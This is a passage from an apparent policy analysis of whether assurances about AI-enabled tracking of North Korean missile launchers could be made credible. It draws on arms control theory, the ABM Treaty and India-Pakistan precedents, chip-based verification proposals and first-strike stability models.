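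Some historical evidence supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could monitor. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

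Arms control agreements between adversaries are rare, but a 2026 book by Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make them possible. Some agreements rely on light monitoring and others on intensive inspections, which states choose when they expect deception. A new government in Washington or Seoul might therefore have a better chance of reaching an agreement than its predecessor, but an agreement on AI targeting would need intensive inspections, which are the hardest kind to accept.

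### A peaceful state cannot bind its future self

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes a commitment problem that remains even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly. A state may be unable to commit itself to a deal because it will later have good reason to break the deal, and no world government exists to enforce it.

"Rationalist Explanations for War" compares states tempted to strike first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather that both lived in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can believe the other's. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of a broken promise is dead and cannot punish it. A state disarmed by a successful first strike would also be largely unable to punish its attacker.

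Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often rules out every peaceful settlement. In his model, that happens only if the advantage is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war, and the losses from a nuclear war would be enormous. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage still leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

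A rival can also exploit a new capability without attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 1, and a war would cost the weaker state 0.1. In Fearon's model, the stronger state can demand a share equal to its chance of winning plus that cost, because the weaker state would do no better by fighting. If AI raises the stronger state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, that share rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The United States could therefore keep a promise never to attack North Korea's arsenal and still press North Korea harder over sanctions or borders, because both governments would know that the arsenal was vulnerable.

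Before the First World War, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in exchange for peace, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have pushed harder regardless of what it had intended earlier. Powell (2006) found that the different commitment problems in Fearon's article share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. An American breakthrough in tracking launchers would be such a shift, and an unusually sudden one if it came from software that ran on existing satellites.

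An adversary's trust in a promise could make the promise more tempting to break. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when it refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. If North Korea trusted an American promise, it might keep its launchers at their bases and cancel any launch authority it had given subordinates. Both steps would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but they would also make a disarming strike easier.

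An American president can't bind the next one. A promise made when tensions were low would have to last through elections, new technology and perhaps a war in which intelligence agencies reported that North Korea was about to fire. Even a president who had made the promise sincerely might then decide that saving American cities mattered more than keeping it.

### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Governments that want to reassure a rival are usually threatening it as well. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it, because a target that expects punishment anyway has no reason to comply. But making the threat more believable tends to make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. This helps explain why powerful states are surprisingly bad at coercion. American threats have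 succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count them.

AI targeting fits the dilemma closely. The United States wants Kim Jong Un to believe that if he uses a nuclear weapon, American forces will find him and destroy what remains of his arsenal. Better tracking makes that threat more convincing, but it also gives Kim more reason to worry that they might attack even if he hasn't used one. In his paper on Korea, Pauly warns that displaying an ability to target leaders encourages pre-delegation. He adds that even if Washington and Seoul think it obvious that they don't intend to strike first, they should not assume that Pyongyang agrees.

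American policy makes the problem worse by demanding both that North Korea not attack and that it disarm. The United States has to assure North Korea that it will not be harmed as long as it does not attack, while also threatening harm merely for possessing nuclear weapons in order to pressure it into disarming. Pauly recommends setting aside talk of denuclearisation for now, although he acknowledges that this is controversial among allies.

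Another reason is that several states can carry out the threat. South Korea has its own missiles and its own plan to strike the North, so an American promise would not cover everything Kim fears. In the 2026 war, America's partner Israel killed Iran's supreme leader. Pauly calls such partners potential spoilers, because the target may make a deal with one opponent and still be punished by another.

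*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, reports an experiment that supports the central claim. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how the United States should respond to Chinese demands in an imaginary dispute, and varied China's relative power and its record of restraint. More power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible, and participants were more willing to give way when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Survey participants, unlike North Korean generals, risk nothing by being wrong, but the experiment separates the effects of power and reputation, which is hard to do with historical cases.

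By this reasoning, a very powerful state needs an especially good record of keeping its assurances. The United States, whose assurances North Korea would have to judge, has a poor one. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after American and British assurances, and eight years later the two countries' air forces helped to topple its leader. The United States agreed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and abandoned it in 2018.

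### Missile defence as a test

American promises about missile defence are the closest precedent, because interceptors also threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defended sites each, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the treaty to show that governments pursue several arms control aims at once, including stability and advantage over the rival. The Soviets did not need to believe in American goodwill, because they could count the large radars and launchers by satellite.

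The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed protection from terrorists and rogue states and that Russia was no longer an enemy. The United States then offered assurances in place of the treaty's limits. The Obama administration said in its 2010 missile defence review that the system could not cope with a large Russian or Chinese attack and was not intended to affect the strategic balance with either country. Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee, which the United States refused. In 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the most advanced interceptors it had planned for Europe, but Russia still wanted the guarantee.

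For about 20 years, American hardware matched the promise, because the 44 interceptors could stop only a small fraction of Russia's missiles. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly included Russia and China. The assurance could have been sincere in 2010 and still be worthless by 2025, because the government changed and so did its view of what technology could do, as one would expect from Fearon's argument.

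Russian and Chinese distrust also had other causes. Both governments could use American defences to justify weapons they may have wanted anyway. Russia has itself weakened arms control. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The precedent therefore cannot show how a less hostile rival would have received the same assurances.

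A promise about AI would probably be harder to believe than this one about missile defense, because Russia could not inspect a computer program by satellite. Russia could see every interceptor site and estimate how many missiles the system might stop, and it still wanted a treaty.

The precedent is even worse for North Korea. American officials reassured Moscow and Beijing by saying that the interceptors were there to stop a few missiles from states such as North Korea. Washington could easily give China the same kind of assurance about AI, saying that its software for tracking launchers was meant for a smaller country.

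### Assurances that worked for a time

Some assurances have nevertheless changed what states did. Pauly points out that they do not have to be perfectly credible, because a target compares the risk of trusting its opponent with the risk of defying it. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, accepted a bargain with the United States and Britain although he had kept suspecting that they would disarm him and then attack. The two governments had shut possible spoilers out of the talks and shown him intelligence about his own programme, so he could see that confessing would tell them little new.

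Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal although it had seen Qaddafi overthrown four years earlier. The Obama administration helped by keeping the nuclear issue separate from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and by signalling in 2013 that Iran could keep a limited ability to enrich uranium. Patient diplomacy could therefore overcome a bad reputation. But after the United States left the deal, Iran refused a new one despite similarly severe economic threats.

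These cases give only modest reason to hope that assurances about AI targeting would be believed. Libya and Iran were giving up programmes that had not yet produced a bomb, whereas North Korea would be trusting a promise about weapons it already has. Iran could also check whether the United States had lifted sanctions, because its banks and oil companies would notice.

A closer parallel is the September 2018 agreement between the two Koreas to remove some guard posts and create no-fly zones along their border that kept surveillance aircraft further away. Pauly judges that these measures worked as reassurance and would like them restored. Each side could see whether the other's aircraft stayed out without either having to reveal how its sensors worked. The zones did not restrict satellites. They lasted until November 2023, when North Korea launched a spy satellite, South Korea resumed surveillance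 flights near the border, and the North abandoned the agreement.

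## What could make such assurances credible?

An assurance about AI targeting has to meet a stricter standard than the Korean no-fly zones did, because a state with a small arsenal could lose that arsenal within an hour of the first breach. Four questions help to judge any proposal. Can the weaker side see a breach? Would it see the breach before the stronger side benefits? Can it check compliance without either side exposing secrets? Does the stronger side gain anything by agreeing? The answers in the table are rough judgements.

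| Proposal | Is a breach visible? | Before it pays? | Are secrets safe? | Gain for the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on interceptors | Yes | Yes, by years | Yes | Small |
| Cap on radar satellites | Their number, but not always their purpose | Usually | Mostly | Small |
| Short-range missiles moved back | Usually | By hours | Yes | Moderate |
| Sea areas closed to tracking | Rarely | Rarely | No | Small |
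| Pledge not to attack NC3 | Bombing yes, hacking rarely | No | Only without a list of sites | Considerable |
| Guarantees built into AI chips | On registered chips | Perhaps not | If the design works | Uncertain |

### Limiting hardware that others can see

Even secret software needs data, so a limit on the satellites or drones that collect it also limits what the software can do. Interceptors are even better suited to a cap. They are hard to hide, and Pimpale estimates that a large missile defence would take three to five years to build, so a rival would see a breach long before it gave any advantage.

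It would be hard to set the cap low enough to help North Korea. In the earlier example, about three North Korean missiles survived an attack, and the United States needed only 12 interceptors to reduce the chance that any of them got through to 12%. Freezing the American force at 44 would not help North Korea, then. A cap of six would raise the chance to about 49%, but the United States built the system to stop North Korean missiles and is very unlikely to scrap 38 interceptors. A cap of 100 would be easier for Washington to accept, and it would do more for China, which fears a much larger system.

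Satellites raise a different problem because other states can track their orbits without knowing everything the satellites do. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might secretly turn a communications network such as Starlink into a radar network, or disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space. He recommends working out how to inspect such satellites before anyone urgently needs to. A cap would also have to cover commercial satellites, since a government that gave up its own could still buy images from commercial operators.

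Moving missiles back from a border works best for short-range missiles. If a missile with a range of 300 kilometres is 400 kilometres from its target, its launcher must drive 100 kilometres before firing, which takes two and a half hours at 40 kilometres an hour. South Korea's cruise missiles can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, so moving them back would only lengthen the flight. At 900 kilometres an hour, an extra 200 kilometres adds about 13 minutes. That might still make North Korean leaders less eager to delegate launch authority in advance. But missiles launched from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, and North Korea could not easily check that such submarines stayed away.

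### Closing parts of the sea

Su and colleagues suggest limiting how governments use the capabilities they will not give up. They point to the American-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989) as models for handling risky encounters. They also want fewer encounters underwater, where AI is already a concern. They cite a test by Australia, Britain and the United States, reported in December 2023, of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

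The strictest version would bar one side's attack submarines and underwater drones from the waters where the other side's SSBNs patrol. Such a rule would be very hard to enforce. A quiet submarine could enter unnoticed or listen from just outside the boundary. A navy that detected an intruder might not complain, because complaining would reveal how good its sensors are. An attacker would also know from the boundary where to search.

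A ban that covered only drones used for tracking might work slightly better, because a navy can pull a drone out of the water and show it publicly. The United States would have little reason to accept either ban, since it also needs to follow China's other submarines. Neither ban would protect launchers on land, which matter more to North Korea and Pakistan.

### Promising not to attack command systems

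A pledge not to attack NC3 offers the stronger side more. If Kim Jong Un expected his communications to survive a war, he would have less reason to delegate launch authority. If they did survive, the United States would still face a leader who could order his forces to stop.

But the pledge is hard to check. By the time North Korea learned that the United States had bombed a command bunker, it would be too late. A hacker only listening to a network looks much like one preparing to shut it down, so the pledge would have to ban both. American intelligence agencies would resist that, because listening might warn them of a launch. A list of protected command posts would help an attacker find them, but without a list an attacker could claim that it hit one by mistake.

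South Korea also plans to attack the North's command if the North uses a nuclear weapon. The pledge would probably have to lapse at that point, and the two sides would then argue over who had broken it first. Su and colleagues suggest the narrower step of ensuring that nobody uses drones to target nuclear infrastructure. The allies could also stop rehearsing attacks on North Korea's leaders. Pyongyang could at least partly observe this change, and the allies would lose some readiness.

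### What India and Pakistan promised

India and Pakistan have kept a related promise for more than three decades. Their agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), forbids each country to take any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites* reports that they exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year in January 2026, eight months after they had fought.

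Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, explains that the agreement grew out of Pakistan's fear, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, that India would carry out a similar strike. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such a strike by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack such sites, and their officials then took three rounds of talks to put the promise in writing. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared that it would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

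The lists reveal very little. Each country chooses which sites to include, and Mehmood argues that leaving one out is not a violation. The 1999 lists, the only public ones, give rounded coordinates. He estimates that a site could lie anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. The larger circle covers about 113 square kilometres, so the coordinates are precise enough to tell pilots what to avoid but too imprecise to aim a missile.

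Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, attribute the agreement's survival to its narrow aims. They add that it has no means of verification and that outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the agreement to protect cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused because its deterrent depends partly on threatening those targets. In 1994, Pakistan asked India to pull back troops, missiles and long-range aircraft in return, but India did not agree.

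The agreement also leaves out most of what a small nuclear power fears losing. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and any other place that holds nuclear material, possibly including warhead stores. It does not mention missiles, launchers, command posts or communications, or restrict spying or tracking. Mehmood recommends a separate ban on cyber attacks. When India struck Pakistani air and missile bases in May 2025, outsiders could not check whether any of them was on the list.

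Mehmood found no verified attack or plan of attack on a nuclear site between 1988 and 2024, though he accepts that war plans are secret. The promise not to attack these sites is easier to keep than a promise not to attack nuclear weapons. If India bombed a Pakistani enrichment plant, it might spread radiation near its own border, and Pakistan could bomb an Indian plant the next day. A state that had just lost its whole arsenal could not retaliate in kind.

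### Putting the promise in the chip

Inspectors of nuclear weapons can rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that nothing comparable exists for AI.

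In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building something comparable into the chips that run AI.

1. A manufacturer adds a "guarantee processor" to each advanced AI chip and seals the device in an enclosure. Tampering disables it.
2. The guarantee processor keeps track of what the AI chip does, such as how much computing a training run used or what kind of data went into it.
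3. It can then prove a limited claim to a rival, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data.
4. If the parties also want enforcement, the processor blocks any computation that breaks agreed rules. It accepts new rules only if all or most of the participating states have approved them with cryptographic signatures.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that such devices could support "sovereignty guarantees", in which a state promises that its AI work will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, even if the state becomes much stronger in other ways. It might promise not to develop technology such as highly advanced missile defence, or not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons for attack. They consider a promise not to develop such technology extremely hard to verify over the long term. A technology that nobody has foreseen could also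 defeat a deterrent, so a rival would have to monitor a country's entire research system. They speculate that this might become possible if AI running on these chips did most of the research.

The first practical problem is trust in the design, since either side might hide a weakness in it. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency did this to two American encryption standards. One remedy is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and to lock the device if their results differ. North Korea would probably have to rely on China's processor and hope that China had not made a deal with the United States.

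Production is another weak point, because a factory could slip in compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie want international monitors in the factories and close testing of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. That gives a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. By the same formula, the chance is about 10% for a batch of 100 and 1% for a batch of ten. They propose other safeguards, but small batches are a particular worry here because a program that recognises missile launchers needs far fewer chips than training a leading AI model does.

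Hidden chips cause similar trouble. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of advanced chips, with inspections of data centres, but accept that nobody could rule out a secret data centre. A government might also report chips missing and then use them in secret. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, which is reasonable if the aim is to control the most powerful models. But an air force could probably use exempt chips to search satellite pictures for launchers.

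Even a perfect device would have trouble distinguishing nuclear targeting from ordinary image analysis, because a program that finds missile launchers does much the same arithmetic as one that counts lorries for a traffic survey. Aarne and Petrie point out that harm usually depends on what people do with a result. They doubt that a chip could detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs.

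The parties could instead let the chips run only approved models, but a model approved for finding conventional missiles would find nuclear ones too. A rule based on location would be easier to write. Chips might be designed not to process any image taken within listed areas, with boundaries as vague as those in the Indian and Pakistani lists. An analyst could evade this rule by changing an image's coordinates, unless the satellite had signed them cryptographically. The United States would also be unable to use its software to spot launch preparations in those areas, so it would probably reject the rule.

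Timing is the most serious weakness. Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify compliance would often be more stable than ones that enforce rules, because if one side cheats, the other can quickly stop complying. They accept that this would fail if a cheater could win a decisive advantage within hours, which they do not find plausible at present. But a disarming strike on a small arsenal could plausibly win such an advantage, because the missiles need at most about half an hour to arrive. The United States could stop reporting, search for the launchers and attack before North Korea had worked out why the reports had stopped.

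### Why would the stronger side agree?

Pimpale argues that while rivalry over AI stays mild, the leading country has "no real incentive to constrain itself". It would also bargain based on the strength it expects to have later, so the weaker side would have to offer something in return for an agreement. He suggests minerals, market access or claims in space. China could offer some of these, but North Korea has little that the United States wants except restraint with its nuclear weapons.

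If the leader does want a deal, Pimpale thinks it could make its promise believable by putting up collateral. He compares this to a stranded hitchhiker with no cash who leaves his licence with the driver until he can pay. The leader could place missile designs or an AI model in escrow, to be released to the weaker side if the leader cheated. This would do little to protect a state that discovered the cheating only when its arsenal was destroyed.

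He also suggests letting AI systems inspect secret sites and then wiping their memories. At first, closely supervised inspectors from the weaker country would help. This arrangement would protect secrets better than ordinary inspections do, but the weaker country would have to trust an AI system that probably came from its rival. It would need something like Aarne and Petrie's chips to check that the system was honest.

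The best reply to Pimpale's objection is that the leading state would be safer if its rival kept central control and stored its warheads. In the earlier figures, the chance of a wrongful launch in a crisis was 4.9% if five people could order one and 1% if only the national leader could. An agreement that persuaded North Korea to withdraw the other four people's authority would therefore reduce the risk to the United States and its allies by roughly 3.9 percentage points per crisis.

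In return, the United States would give up the chance to disarm North Korea when it was about to attack deliberately. The table shows how many percentage points of protection the United States would lose per crisis. It uses the earlier chances of destroying all 20 launchers (36% with ordinary tracking and 82% with excellent tracking) and invented chances of a deliberate attack.

| Chance of a deliberate attack | Cost with ordinary tracking | Cost with excellent tracking |
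|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.2 |

The agreement is worthwhile wherever the loss is below 3.9. With ordinary tracking, that is true in every row, but with excellent tracking it is true only if a deliberate attack is unlikely. The true loss is somewhat higher, because even an incomplete strike might save some cities. Pimpale's objection is therefore strong for a leader who trusts their software and expects a war, and weaker for one who doubts the software or doubts that war is coming. The gain also disappears if North Korea would have kept central control anyway, as China did for decades.

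Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result with a model of two rival blocs. Suppose each bloc values winning the AI race up to 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning. They find that even a 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both blocs in an agreement. These odds fit the United States and China much better than the United States and North Korea.

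Suppose the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning otherwise, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, which is less than keeping the present balance. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99%, cheating is worth about 1.24, and the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 20% to deter it.

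### One exchange, worked through

Suppose the United States and South Korea offer to keep surveillance aircraft and drones at least 100 kilometres from North Korea, and ask it to store its warheads away from its missiles. North Korea would have good reason to refuse. If all 60 warheads went into three storage sites, as in the earlier example, limits on tracking launchers would not protect them, because an attacker could strike the sites instead.

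A better bargain would let North Korea keep ten warheads on scattered launchers if it stored the other 50 at least 80 kilometres from any missile. The limits on tracking would protect the ten. The table uses the illustrative assumption that these limits cut the chance of destroying each launcher from 95% to 90% or 80%.

| Arrangement | Chance that no warhead survives |
|---|---|
| All 60 in three storage sites | 86% |
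| 50 stored and ten on launchers, no limits on tracking | 51% |
| The same, with each launcher's risk cut to 90% | 30% |
| The same, with each launcher's risk cut to 80% | 9% |
| All 60 on scattered launchers, no limits on tracking | 4.6% |

The United States would face ten armed launchers instead of as many as 60. To check this, inspectors could pick launchers at random from those declared unarmed, and North Korea could drive those launchers to an agreed place to be tested for neutrons. The inspectors would not need to enter a missile base, where they might learn information useful to an attacker.

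North Korea could cheat by hiding warheads. Outside estimates of its arsenal run from 60 to 100, so even with 50 in storage, nobody could be sure that only ten remained elsewhere. Neutron detectors could miss hidden warheads, because shielding can block some neutrons and a uranium warhead emits far fewer than a plutonium one. Detectors also wouldn't find a pre-delegation order left in a general's safe. If North Korea broke the agreement openly, convoys carrying the stored warheads would need at least two hours to reach the launchers.

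The United States could cheat faster. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour crosses 100 kilometres in under eight minutes, and a stealthy drone might cover that distance undetected. The bargain would also leave American engineers free to improve the software that searches satellite pictures. During those first two hours, only the ten armed launchers would protect North Korea.

The two sides could limit their initial risk by moving in stages, starting with ten stored warheads and one stretch of the border. Each would learn whether the other kept to the visible terms. But North Korea would still learn nothing about American software, so it would probably insist on keeping some armed launchers outside storage even after the last stage.

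## Do these changes make a first strike more likely?

If North Korea keeps ten armed launchers scattered in its hills, an American attack is less likely to disarm it, which gives Washington a reason not to try. But those launchers could fire at any moment, and an American president who expected a launch might want to destroy them first. Pre-delegating launch authority and mating warheads to missiles can have both effects in any small arsenal. Whether they make a first strike more likely depends on which effect is larger and on how much the two sides already fear each other.

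### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational sides could frighten each other into a war neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) introduced the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks so.

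Schelling found that such fears do not turn a small chance of shooting into a large one if both people calculate coolly and each knows the basic chance that the other will shoot for no good reason. If that chance is too low to justify shooting first, both can see this, and neither has any further reason to fear the other. If it is high enough to make one of them shoot, the other knows this and tries to shoot first.

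In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being attacked by surprise −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Neither side attacks as long as each puts the chance of an irrational attack below 50%. Peace holds if the chance is 20% for both, but if it rises to 80% for just one of them, both attack.

Fears compound when people act out of nervousness, because each person's visible fright makes the other more likely to shoot. Schelling showed that the same spiral can occur between governments acting rationally. A government that grows more afraid of an attack may decide to act on weaker evidence of one, which gives its rival more to fear.

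Secret software makes the calm outcome harder to reach, because that outcome requires each side to know how likely the other is to attack. North Korean officials don't know what American software can find or whether a president would trust it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that nuclear powers in this position will move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Using a computer to estimate the risk of attack may not make the estimate any better. The Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), but such a program still depends on what its users tell it to look for.

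### A threshold for striking first

A simpler model shows what could tip a government into attacking. Let F be the cost a state expects if it strikes first, and A the cost it expects if the other side does. Peace costs nothing. The state puts the chance that the other side will attack at q. Striking costs F for certain, while waiting costs qA on average, so the state does better by striking if

q > F/A.

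If a state would lose 80 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, F/A is 0.8, and the state should wait unless it is more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. If it would lose only 50 by striking first, the threshold falls to 50%. If the two losses are equal, a first strike isn't justified however likely an attack seems, because striking first wouldn't reduce the loss.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, made a similar comparison for American and Soviet forces. They found no undue instability but warned that merely cutting the number of weapons could make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more than the totals. By this reasoning, a small arsenal kept in a few known places is a tempting target for a first strike.

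The model leaves out a leader's other choices, such as talking to the rival or waiting an hour for better information. In peacetime, q is probably so low that no plausible ratio would justify an attack. The threshold matters in a severe crisis or during a conventional war, when q could be much higher.

### Use-or-lose pressure

Suppose a weak state would suffer losses of 80 if it struck first. If half of its weapons would survive an attack, its losses from being struck first would be 100, because it could still threaten the attacker's cities and bargain for an end to the war. If AI helps the attacker find nearly every weapon, the weak state would have nothing left to bargain with, and its losses from being struck first would be 160. The probability of attack above which striking first would reduce its expected losses therefore falls from 80% to 50%.

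The government's estimate of q may also rise, since a rival is more likely to attempt an attack it expects to succeed. Suppose the estimate rises from 40% to 55%. At 55%, the government would have waited under the old threshold but would strike under the new one. This can happen even if the software doesn't work.

But a weak state has little reason to use its weapons before losing them if using them would be suicidal. If North Korea fired a nuclear weapon at an American city, it would expect the United States to destroy its government, so its loss from striking first might also be 160. The ratio would then be 1, and Kim Jong Un would gain nothing by going first.

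Firing early makes sense for a leader only if he thinks it could stop the war. He might hit a port or airbase that an invading army needed and keep other weapons in reserve to threaten cities. North Korea's 2022 law allows for something like this, since it permits nuclear use to stop a war from spreading and to seize the initiative. The pressure to fire early is therefore greatest when a weak state is losing a conventional war and its leader fears for his remaining weapons and believes a few nuclear explosions would make the enemy stop.

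Pre-delegation and dispersal can relieve this pressure by making it less dangerous to wait. If officers could retaliate with surviving weapons after the leader's death, the loss from being struck first might fall from 160 back towards 100, and the threshold would rise towards 80%. Relieving this pressure was one purpose of the Soviet Perimeter system.

### How the stronger side may respond

The same measures change the stronger side's calculation. Suppose a full attack by the weak state would do 100 units of damage to the stronger side, and striking first would limit the damage from any retaliation to 60. If only the weak state's leader can order retaliation, and a decapitation attack has a 50% chance of preventing that order, the stronger side expects 30 units of damage from striking first. If it thinks a full attack is more than 30% likely, it expects more damage from waiting, so 30% is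 its threshold for striking first.

In the earlier example, giving launch authority to five officers cut the chance of no retaliation from 50% to about 3%. The stronger side would then expect to lose about 58 by striking first, and its threshold for striking would rise to 58%. But its estimate of q may also rise, especially if it sees warheads moving. The table uses invented estimates of q to follow one severe crisis.

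| What the weak state does | Stronger side's estimate of q | Its threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves launch authority with the leader alone | 40% | 30% | Strikes |
| Authorises five officers, and the rival believes it | 45% | 58% | Waits |
| Authorises five officers, and the rival thinks there is an even chance that it has | 45% | 44% | Strikes |
| Authorises five officers, is believed, and visibly mounts warheads | 65% | 58% | Strikes |

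Pre-delegation prevents a strike here if it raises the threshold above the rival's estimate of q, but it would provoke one if it raised an estimate that started below the threshold to above it. In a milder crisis, it might change nothing. For example, if q started at 10% and rose by the same amounts, the stronger side would wait in every row.

Mounting warheads during a crisis looks much like preparing to fire them, so a believable order delegating launch authority is less likely to provoke an attack if it moves no warheads than if it comes with visible preparations. An order kept secret from the rival doesn't affect its decision about whether to strike first.

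AI can cancel the benefit of pre-delegation. If better tracking cut retaliatory damage from 60 to 20, the stronger side's threshold would fall to about 19%, even with five officers ready to give the order. Interceptors have a similar effect. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that nationwide defences deployed by either superpower against the other's missiles would generally reduce first-strike stability.

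Schelling concluded from such reasoning that a state may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying for its rival's warning system. He compared this to a business partner who buys a padlock for the shared vault because the other partner cannot afford one.

A weak state may also raise q on purpose. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls, so that the other side backs down to end the risk. He described the brink as a steepening slope where a person may slip despite trying not to. Even a 1% risk each week adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks. A weak state that arms its missiles to frighten a rival into talks relies on that rival to choose talks over a first strike.

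### Preventive attack

The model so far describes pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an attack is coming. A state may also strike preventively, because it expects its position to get worse, even if it is sure that its rival has no plan to attack.

Suppose the stronger side would suffer 20 units of damage if it struck launchers still in their garages, and 60 if war began after they had dispersed. It would do better to strike at once if it thought the chance of war, started by either side, was more than one in three. If dispersal did not increase the damage, the stronger side would gain nothing by striking early and could wait to see whether war came.

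The most dangerous time may be the hours when a small force is getting ready. A rival that sees launchers leaving their bases, or convoys bringing warheads to the launchers, has more reason to expect an attack. It also has a last chance to strike while the force is exposed. A state can shorten this period by practising dispersal. It can avoid much of it by keeping some armed weapons away from their bases in peacetime, as India and China may now do at sea, but it then runs a daily risk of accidents.

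AI could create a similar motive over years. If a leading country needed two to five years to turn its advantage into the ability to disarm a rival, as Pimpale estimates, the rival would have that long to act while its own arsenal still worked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a related race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Each side would suffer if unsafe AI caused a catastrophe, whoever had deployed it. That harm reduces the value of going first and the value of coming second equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the loser gets almost nothing, both sides rush, however terrible the catastrophe might be.

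This result does not carry over directly to a nuclear attack. A state that doesn't fire may avoid nuclear war, so the harm from that war does not cancel out when comparing a strike with waiting. A few missiles from Pakistan or North Korea could not stop American AI research, and retaliation would be devastating. A government that feared losing the AI race might still take smaller risks, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres or arming its own missiles sooner.

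The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. Winter-Levy argues that the winner cannot simply dictate to a loser that can still retaliate, though this no longer holds if AI does remove the loser's ability to retaliate. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides may hold back if the danger from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. That model concerns the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's starts with the race already under way.

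### The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

The closest recent test of these arguments began on 22 April 2025, when an attack at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 26 people. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, which Pakistan denies, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). Christopher Clary reconstructs what followed in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

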